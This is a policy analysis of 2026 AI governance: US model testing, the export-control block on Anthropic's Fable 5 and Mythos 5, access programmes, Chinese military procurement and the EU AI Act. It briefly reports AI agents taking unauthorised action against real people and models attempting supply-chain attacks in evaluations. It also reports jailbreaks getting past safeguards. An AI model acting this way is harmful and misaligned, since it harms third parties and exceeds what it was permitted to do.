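In July, the Congressional Research Service identified several ways the cybersecurity programme could fall short. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or 30 days might be too short to find the dangers. Participating companies could also face detailed questions about their models' design and training data. Storing the answers in federal computer systems would make those systems more attractive to hackers.

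### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House accord of 29 September relied instead on private auditors. Leaders of several AI companies signed it after meeting Trump and agreed to internal and external reviews of their work, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) lists the commitments as strong internal controls to monitor what the models can do, internal teams to run those controls, cooperation with independent outside auditors, and an independent committee to supervise the teams. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

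The companies hire the auditors, as listed companies hire accounting firms. Such an auditor can publish more freely than an NSA official but has a reason to keep its client happy. Much depends on who appoints the committee and whether its reports are public.

Five days later Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head the Super Intelligence Force, with three other officials sharing the leadership. The force will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Trump's full announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The force reports to the president and his chief of staff.

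David Sacks, who previously held the informal title of AI czar, was a venture capitalist. Clayton is a financial lawyer who used to chair the stock market regulator and has no background in technology. He has called AI a national security issue and opposed a pause in its development, arguing that other countries would carry on.

The other leaders include Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and then wrote the memo that justified designating it a supply chain risk. He now helps coordinate the whole government's dealings with AI companies, including Anthropic, which is still in litigation with his department. None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, although Lutnick had made CAISI the industry's main point of contact for testing only 16 months earlier.

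*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that by mid-October the force had begun work and told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* described the 120 days as the deadline for a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role in managing them, which makes the report due in February 2027. Congress has not passed a broad law on AI, so it is unclear what the force could do to a company that did not report an incident.

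Some of that pressure could come from prosecutors. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate investigations involving AI and act as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. The task force includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Its stated purposes are to protect American AI from misuse and to support innovation "without burdensome regulation".

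The force has also taken up the accord. By 4 December, company representatives had met US officials to discuss how to carry it out. They promised to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and the White House said the committee should meet by 31 January 2027. Private firms would therefore do the checking, and a body led by an intelligence chief would follow their progress.

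### What can only a state test?

The argument that some tests depend on secret knowledge is most persuasive for nuclear weapons. If a model gives two confident answers about how part of a warhead behaves, perhaps only a weapons designer can tell which is wrong. The designer cannot publish the correct answers, because they would be a guide to building a bomb. This explains why a civilian institute would want the Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, on its task force.

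The argument is weaker for biology, because much of the relevant science is published in ordinary journals and many civilian researchers understand it. AISI wrote and marked its microbiology questions without needing a defence ministry to run the test. Government scientists may still know which steps are hardest when someone tries to turn a microbe into a weapon. Dstl, a defence laboratory, could advise on those steps while civilian testers lead the work.

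The state's claim to special knowledge is hardest to defend in cybersecurity. Private firms test their clients' security by breaking into their computers, and AISI worked with one of these firms, Trail of Bits, to design its early cyber tests. In 2026 AISI published assessments of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks. The NSA can add knowledge of secret flaws and of how foreign spies operate. But Executive Order 14409 gives the agency its greatest authority in cybersecurity, where civilian testers have shown most clearly that they can do the work.

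Keeping the benchmark secret is also meant to stop a developer from training its model on the questions. But AISI already kept its methods confidential in 2024 to prevent manipulation, while it was a civilian institute with "safety" in its name, so this kind of secrecy does not require an intelligence agency to do the testing.

Security agencies also have networks with no connection to the internet, which recent events have made more valuable. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. It later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install). An isolated network would have made it much harder for the agents to reach anyone. This is a good reason for civilian testers to borrow secure facilities, and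 AISI has since tightened the security of its own.

### Secrecy, narrower tests and testers who use the models

A secret threshold can be wrong in either direction without outsiders noticing. If the NSA set it too high, a model that could disable a hospital might reach the public without special handling, while too low a threshold might lead a company to delay a harmless product.

The British experience suggests that a testing body can focus on security and still publish some of its findings. Kyle said in Munich that the government could not publicly discuss AISI's model test results but would share them with allies. In December 2025 AISI acknowledged that it had mostly shared results within government and with AI companies, and it published a report on trends across more than 30 models because it thought the public needed the information. AISI therefore became more open after it was renamed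 the AI Security Institute, at least about general trends. CAISI became less open, and had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, according to AP.

The tests can also become narrower when a security agency decides what they cover. The British institute, CAISI's mandate and the executive order differ considerably.

| Question about a model | AISI | CAISI's 2025 mandate | Threshold in Executive Order 14409 |
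|---|---|---|---|
| Can it help someone break into computers? | Tested | Named as a priority | The only criterion |
| Can it help someone make a chemical or biological weapon? | Tested | Named as a priority | Not considered |
| Would it act against its operators' wishes? | Tested | Mentioned only for hidden behaviour in adversaries' models | Not considered |
| Does it treat groups of people unfairly? | No longer a focus | Not mentioned | Not considered |

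The order would not cover a model that gave excellent guidance on biological weapons but was mediocre at hacking. CAISI could still test such a model under the May agreements, so the gap is in the new process, not in government testing as a whole. But the president signed the order, and its process has a deadline and the NSA's backing, so a developer short of time may treat it as the more important test.

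Tests of how models behave have already found problems that tests of hacking skill would miss. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Both hospitals and armies would want to know this before installing the model.

The testers' interests are harder to assess, because the evidence would probably be secret. The CDAO has bought models and sat on the task force that tests them, and it or the NSA might test a model less strictly if the Pentagon hopes to use it. But a military user also has a strong reason to find faults, since its people will depend on the product. The conflict of interest is greater for flaws in other people's software, which the NSA may prefer to keep secret.

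As a partial remedy, the order tells the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with industry, the NSA and CISA to find and confirm software vulnerabilities and distribute repairs. If the clearinghouse works, a weakness that a model discovers during testing could reach the people able to fix it. But the order does not require the NSA to hand over every flaw it learns of. In July, the Congressional Research Service also noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

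## Who may use or test the strongest models?

In 2026 most organisations could not get the models that were best at finding flaws. The restrictions began in April, when Anthropic chose who could use its Mythos models. In June the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and the company took both offline worldwide. It restored one to some US organisations after about two weeks and the other to the public after about 18 days. The White House later asked American developers not to give Britain's AISI new models until US officials had tested them, but reportedly dropped the request in October.

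### Anthropic chooses its users

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it said it did not plan to release the model to everyone. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used to run firewalls. It let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic limited the number of users because it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably stop attackers from using the model to find such flaws.

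The first users were 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including some that work in power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each new member had to meet the company's security requirements and have code on which a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

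These criteria favour organisations whose code many others run. A firm that sells record-keeping software to thousands of hospitals might qualify, but a single hospital almost certainly would not. This preference makes sense if the firm fixes its software and the hospitals install the fixes. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic wrote that checking, reporting and patching them was now the bottleneck.

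On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had filters called classifiers, which sent requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers also rerouted apparent attempts at distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable's answers. The restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, went to the Glasswing partners without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic repeated this split in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which AWS (2026) describes as the same underlying model.

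| Version | Who could have it | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June | Anyone | Cyber, biology and chemistry safeguards on |
| Mythos 5, June | Glasswing partners | Cyber safeguards off |
| Biology programme, planned in June | A small number of life-science researchers | Biology and chemistry safeguards off, cyber safeguards on |
| Mythos 5.1, September | A set of US organisations | Full cyber and biology capabilities available |

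Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the public version came less than three months after Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic said outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks. AISI, however, made progress towards one during brief testing. Anthropic also began keeping all customer data from both versions for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

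OpenAI has its own vetted access programme, Daybreak, and it also restricted access to a model in June. On 26 June, after a request from the administration, it released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* and Fortune (2026) both reported that the government had approved the partners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes an announcement of the same date that mentions only partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The announcement is apparently OpenAI's, though the law firm does not name the developer. Its wording could mean that officials had approved the list or only that they had seen it.

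### The order of 12 June

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals without a licence. The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

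The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it complied by disabling both models for everyone, including the American customers the government had not told it to cut off. Its other models stayed online.

Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. When they prompted it, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was not unique to Fable, because less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws and produced the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it wanted its product back on sale. The company also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

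The government also had a case for acting quickly. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using what Anthropic called the strongest cyber capabilities of any model. Officials who learned within days that someone had got past the safeguards could not know how much further the next person would get. The model would have stayed online during a long investigation. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence might use them.

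Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law. The company thought that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

### An unusual use of export law

Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence because a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

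Mayer Brown considers this use of both powers new. When someone in London uses Claude over the internet, the model stays in its data centre and only the answers travel. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked the power. Nor had anyone used a rule about China, Russia and similar countries to restrict every foreign national in the world, including citizens of US allies.

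Four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask for his evidence and criteria. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily before issuing the order, and whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

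Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted suspicions that the administration was singling out Anthropic because of its fight with the Pentagon. The government was also restricting access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so Anthropic was not its only concern. But OpenAI received a request and Anthropic a legal order with penalties, which supports the suspicion. Timing might explain some of the difference, because GPT-5.6 was not yet public and Anthropic's Fable 5 was already in use.

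### How the block ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. So the version with fewer safeguards became available again first, probably because the government knew who would be using it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases".

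Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also stopped harmless coding requests more often than before.

Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, to warn them quickly about serious jailbreaks and to supply staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued existing work. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to these commitments. The executive order issued ten days before the block had made cooperation voluntary, but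 a developer that saw the block might well conclude that cooperating was safer.

Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored access only for a set of US organisations and was still consulting the government about international partners. Mythos 5.1 also went only to US organisations at first. Lutnick had already withdrawn the licence requirement by then, so this second limit may have rested on an informal understanding between Anthropic and the government, which would be harder than a licence requirement for Congress to question or a customer to challenge in court.

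### Britain's testers have to wait

AISI was among the organisations that did not receive Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month but wrote that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to reach more "domestic and international partners".

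On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models until the US government had tested them. An unnamed senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems first, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Anthropic declined to comment to Politico and that OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

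A British official, also speaking anonymously, confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. In its public statement, the British government said only that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request covered models the two companies had launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.

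AISI's test of Astra could be consistent with what the official said, because US testers may have examined Astra first, or OpenAI may not have followed the policy in that case. Anthropic may have withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request, but it has not publicly given a reason, and Politico reported only that the company appeared to have complied.

The administration had a plausible reason to test new models first. A new model may find flaws in American government networks, and even a friendly government could learn of them before the United States fixed them. But AISI had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards and had come closer to a universal jailbreak than the other outside testers whose results Anthropic described. If US testers need most of the time before a release, AISI may get only a few days to look for problems they missed.

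On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and that developers could again give AISI early access. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). On 6 October Anthropic had expanded its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which gives approved security professionals three levels of access to models including Mythos 5.1. The company said that existing Glasswing members, some of them foreign, would move into one of these levels. Both reports suggest that the restrictions were loosening, but neither shows that AISI has received Mythos 5.1.

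### Did US agencies keep using Anthropic's models?

Parts of the US government could still get Anthropic's models while the Pentagon was calling the company a supply chain risk. Business Today (2026) reported that US government agencies were among the first users of Mythos Preview, although Anthropic named none among its launch partners. In June, Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for trusted partners, including government agencies as well as companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026) reported that Anthropic added Fable 5.1 to its product for government customers in September.

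These reports are good evidence that agencies had permission to use the models, but weaker evidence that they used Mythos in their daily work, since none names an agency that did. There was no legal contradiction, because the San Francisco court had suspended Trump's wider ban in March and the remaining designation applies only to Pentagon work.

### The case for defending home first

It matters a great deal whether attackers or defenders first get a model that finds software flaws. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have models as strong as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. A limited release gives defenders that time to fix flaws. Each additional user also adds another account that a spy could steal. The government can investigate and prosecute misuse much more easily at home, and it is responsible for its own country's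 hospitals and power grids before those of other countries.

People abroad benefit too, because much of the world runs the same software. Mythos Preview found flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, and the developers have fixed the ones Anthropic described. A hospital in Kenya can install those fixes without access to the model. In August Anthropic also began offering Mythos 5's cyber capabilities through other security companies' products and set aside $35 million in usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

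These benefits do not reach software that only foreign organisations use. If a regional power company in Portugal runs control software from a small local supplier, no American partner has a reason to examine it, but an attacker with a comparable model might. Repairs to widely used software can also create a short-term danger, because an attacker can study a published repair to find the flaw. An operator that has had no early warning must then install the repair before the attacker exploits the flaw.

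Nationality is also a crude measure of risk. A foreign government can put pressure on its citizens, which is one reason to restrict technology that could help its spies. But the June order treated a British bank's security team the same as a Russian intelligence officer, and would not have restricted an American criminal. Anthropic's criteria for Glasswing are a better measure of risk because they are based on how much damage an attack would do and whether the organisation can keep the model secure.

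### Costs abroad

The June block disrupted businesses immediately. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration among cybersecurity and technology companies. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to consider whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of their AI users. Such controls could mean that a bank with staff from 40 countries has to give colleagues on the same security team different tools.

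Axios reported that losing the models had "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities. The size of the effect is unclear because nobody has published a count of the flaws that went unrepaired or the attacks that succeeded as a result. Foreign Glasswing members may have been able to use Mythos Preview instead, since Anthropic's statement implies it was unaffected. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview comparable to Mythos 5 or only somewhat weaker in most cases.

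Operators abroad have also been less sure of access than those in the United States. In September the Emirati technology site tbreak found that Fable 5.1 was available in the country but could not confirm access to Mythos 5.1. American local governments, meanwhile, could apply to a programme worth up to $15 million, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*.

The episode also gave allied governments a reason to depend less on American companies. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited it to the G7 as a warning, and European officials renewed their calls for "AI sovereignty", according to the website The State of AI. Building a model as capable as Mythos would take a long time and a lot of money. A foreign company that needs a replacement sooner could turn to a Chinese model such as Kimi K2.7, which Lutnick's order did not restrict. Anthropic itself said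 that Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws as Fable 5 in the Amazon report.

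## How are developers tied to the state outside the United States?

Anthropic could bargain with the Pentagon because it controlled a model that the military wanted. Many developers outside the United States lack that control. Most Chinese AI laboratories publish their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so China's armed forces can run the models without asking anyone. Israel's defence ministry depended on a foreign supplier, Microsoft, which withdrew some services from it in 2025. The European Union's main AI law covers civilian products and leaves military use to national governments.

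### Civil-military fusion in China

Civil-military fusion is China's policy of joining civilian and defence research and industry. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces its origins to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged military-linked state companies to make civilian goods as well, so that the defence industry would help the civilian economy. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it central to defence planning. Xi wants a single system in which the People's Liberation Army (PLA) can draw on civilian technology and civilian firms can compete for defence contracts. Beijing has used the term less in public in recent years, but its aims for the defence sector have not changed.

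Chinese law also lets the state demand help from companies. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to assist state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. A developer that received a request from an intelligence service would therefore have little legal ground for refusing and could not tell its customers about the request. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian resources once it has ordered a mobilisation. Neither law, however, requires a company to bid for a routine army contract.

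In practice, the PLA does not seem to need to compel suppliers to sell to it for routine purchases. McFaul and his co-authors counted 3,789 organisations that bid for its AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024, of which only 1,560 won one. A first contract can lead to unadvertised ones, often with better margins than civilian sales, and registered military suppliers can receive subsidies. These figures do not show what would happen to a well-known developer that publicly turned the army down.

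### What the PLA's procurement records show

The best open evidence on Chinese military AI comes from notices that the PLA posts when it wants to buy something or has chosen a supplier. McFaul and his co-authors, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, studied the award notices, and *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from the same center, covers the requests. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, which Cheung and Lau (2025) wrote for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, focuses on one developer's models. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) draws on the company's own database of Chinese procurement.

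| Study | Sample | How the researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|
| McFaul and colleagues | 2,857 contract awards, 2023–2024 | Keyword searches, then sorting by language models, with a subset checked by hand |
| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 requests for bids, 2023–2024 | Keyword searches and language models, then manual reading of a large subset |
| Cheung and Lau | Dozens of procurement documents from six months of 2025 | Documents that explicitly call for tools based on DeepSeek's models |
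| Datenna | 1,617 tenders, out of more than 850,000 records since 2020 | Two Chinese keywords, translated as "smart" and "intelligence" |

The totals depend heavily on what each group counted as AI. Probasco and her co-authors included robots, virtual reality and data systems, so they found more than five times as many requests in two years as Datenna found in over five years. None of the totals is a good measure of how much AI the PLA has. All four also rely on public notices, so they miss classified purchases.

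State-owned companies and research institutions with defence ties made up 11 of the army's top 15 suppliers. But among the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were firms that did not describe themselves as state-owned, and these firms won more contracts than either of the other two groups. Some of them almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state. The contracts with a published value totalled $535.5 million and averaged about $256,000, enough for a prototype or some servers but not a major weapons system.

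Requests are better evidence of which models China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports requests for models made by DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In August 2025 one unit asked for a DeepSeek system that could translate, draft documents, compare images and analyse flight paths. Another request was for a system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which are under US export controls, for research with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.

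The requests continued in 2026. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes purchasing records from a joint report on Chinese models that two US House committees published on 20 November. A notice from May listed four model families (DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax) that had to work on an internal military network with no internet connection. A notice of 2 July was for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records. One of 10 July specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where staff practise on computer systems, and included an "intelligent attack" function. A unit in Anhui Province had requested the same function in March 2025, so the two notices may belong to one project.

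A request for a system proves only that somebody in the army wanted it. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Cheung had seen (Taipei Times, 2025), and the requests that Probasco and her co-authors studied are no longer online. The DeepSeek notices are also a tiny share of the total, since the PLA's platform posts around 25,000 notices a day.

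There is some direct evidence of use, though not in combat. Cheung and Lau cite a senior engineer at a state aircraft design institute, who said in May 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in its research. They also found that some Chinese military researchers had doubts. Specialists at an army academy wrote that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes gave high-risk tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively, and others complained that tests were too small to support firm conclusions. The PLA is clearly trying to buy and experiment with commercial models, but the public record does not show how far it trusts them in the field.

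### An army needs no consent to use open weights

DeepSeek may have had no part in any of these purchases, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights and source code. By March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen alone.

The suppliers in the DeepSeek contracts were mostly private companies that build the model into a product. Cheung and Lau's main example is Shanxi 100 Trust, a computer maker from a coal-mining region, which sells servers based on Huawei's chips and is allowed to work on classified projects. A company like this cooperates with the army by choice, but the developer whose model runs on the servers may not know about the sale.

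American businesses use Chinese models in the same way. Airbnb told the House investigators that it ran customised versions of Qwen on computers in the United States for customer support. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash both said that they had never paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. The PLA can likewise use Qwen without dealing with Alibaba, so a tender that names a model is evidence of the army's interest in it but almost no evidence of the developer's involvement.

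Evidence of cooperation has to come from other sources, and there is less of it. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. Such visits would be stronger evidence than a tender because they involve the company itself. However, readers cannot check the committees' sources, and the chairmen were arguing for tighter limits on Chinese models.

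Once an army has a model's weights, it decides how to use the model. The developer has no filters to adjust, no cloud service to switch off and no engineers on site. It cannot rely on trained refusals either, since the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimates that a user could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's latest model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A licence can still forbid certain uses, but it would be very hard for the developer to enforce on a military network with no outside connection.

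Developers outside China also release models that armed forces can use without the developer's consent. The French company Mistral, for example, has released several under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not restrict military use, so both the French army and China's People's Liberation Army could run them.

Keeping a model closed gives a developer more control, but not complete control. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many collected by Jamestown, and found that military researchers had used outputs from American models to train their own. According to NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, which carried the review, researchers in a PLA intelligence and cyber unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive military source code. They then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to do the same work inside military networks.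 Researchers at a university close to the weapons industry used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for monitoring social media, although Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In both cases the researchers got useful outputs but not the model itself, and the developer could still look for such accounts and close them.

The Chinese notices give a lot of detail about what the PLA wants. Probasco and her co-authors call them "strikingly explicit" and think the PLA wrote them this way to attract commercial firms that had not worked with it before. The Pentagon has said little about the limits in its own AI contracts, but secrecy is easier to challenge in the United States, where lawsuits by The Intercept and Anthropic have made some of its documents public.

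### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Israel's military used Microsoft's Azure cloud during the war in Gaza. Manila Bulletin's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) recounts a February 2025 AP investigation, which found that the military's use of Microsoft products had risen sharply after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. AP cited internal Microsoft data on storage and large amounts of AI translation. It also reported that the military used Azure to compile information gathered through mass surveillance.

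On 6 August the Guardian published an article about an Israeli military unit's use of Azure. Microsoft announced a review of the allegations nine days later, according to *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to staff from Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president. The review found preliminary evidence supporting reports of a surveillance system in Gaza and the West Bank. On 25 September Smith told staff that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit within the defence ministry.

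Crouse (2025) reported in *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry's Azure Access After Surveillance Report* that Microsoft cut off only specified Defense Ministry subscriptions, including particular cloud storage and AI services. Its cybersecurity services to Israel continued, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025). Microsoft was therefore withdrawing from one use of its products while remaining a supplier to the Israeli state.

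Microsoft may also have acted too late to affect the data. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* relays the Guardian's account that the unit, known as Unit 8200, had kept a huge store of intercepted calls in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands. Within days of the August article, the unit apparently moved the data out of the country. Intelligence sources said it planned to transfer the calls to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian. If the account is right, the unit moved the calls more than a month before Microsoft cut off the services.

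The case shows that a cloud company may learn little about what a customer is doing from running the computers. The company can measure how much the customer stores and which services it uses, because it has to provide and bill for them. Those measurements might show a very large audio archive and a lot of translation from Arabic, but that pattern could come from the recorded calls of a few hundred suspects over many years or from everyone's calls over a few weeks. To tell which, the company would have to examine the customer's files or hear from somebody who knew what was in them. Microsoft began its review because journalists had found people who knew what the files contained.

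This weakens OpenAI's argument that hosting its model in the cloud will let it verify how the Pentagon uses it. OpenAI is better placed in one respect, because filters that scan each request reveal more than storage totals do. But the Pentagon's work is on classified networks, where a newspaper is less likely to find out what the company has missed.

Microsoft could refuse partly because it was a foreign company with many other customers. It applied its own terms of service, and Smith wrote in his message that Microsoft is "not a government or a country" and decides what to offer its customers. Israel could look for another supplier, as the unit reportedly did, but had no obvious way to compel Microsoft.

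### European law and the military exclusion

The EU's AI Act would not have restricted a purely military system for analysing the intercepted calls, even though they were stored in the Netherlands. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as armies.

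The Act's preamble gives two reasons: the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and international law is a more suitable framework for the use of force. The first reason does limit what the EU may regulate. The second leaves a gap, because international law requires many states to review new weapons but not to publish the results. As a result, neither EU law nor international law helps a citizen find out how an army tested its software.

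The word "exclusively" matters most for general-purpose models. Suppose a French company sells the same model to a hospital, which uses it to summarise patients' notes, and to the army, which uses it to suggest targets. The model is not exclusively military, so the company must document it and publish a summary of its training data, as the Act requires for general-purpose models. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the company must also test it for dangerous capabilities and report serious incidents. The army benefits from this civilian testing, but according to the preamble, the company's duties do not limit how the army uses the model, including to choose targets.

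If the company trains a separate version with fewer refusals and sells it only to the army, that version probably falls outside the Act. EU law would then require the company to document and test its other version, but not the army's version, which refuses less. If the police later used the army's version to identify suspects, the Act would apply to that use, because the exclusion does not cover law enforcement. The boundary could be hard to draw, because a police force and a domestic intelligence service may run the same search on the same photographs for different purposes.

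Britain has left the EU, so the Act does not bind its government, though it does bind British companies that sell AI in the EU. AISI works with a defence laboratory, but it can test unreleased American models only if their developers agree. In September 2026 the White House asked to test new models first, which showed that even a close ally has little power to set the terms.

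## Do security ties change what safety researchers study and publish?

A government can influence safety research without dictating its conclusions. It can fund some topics and not others, control who sees models or secret information, prevent results from being published, and limit who may do the work. In 2026 the US government restricted access, stopped publishing some research and excluded people by nationality. There is much less evidence that security funding has drawn researchers away from other topics.

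### Funding

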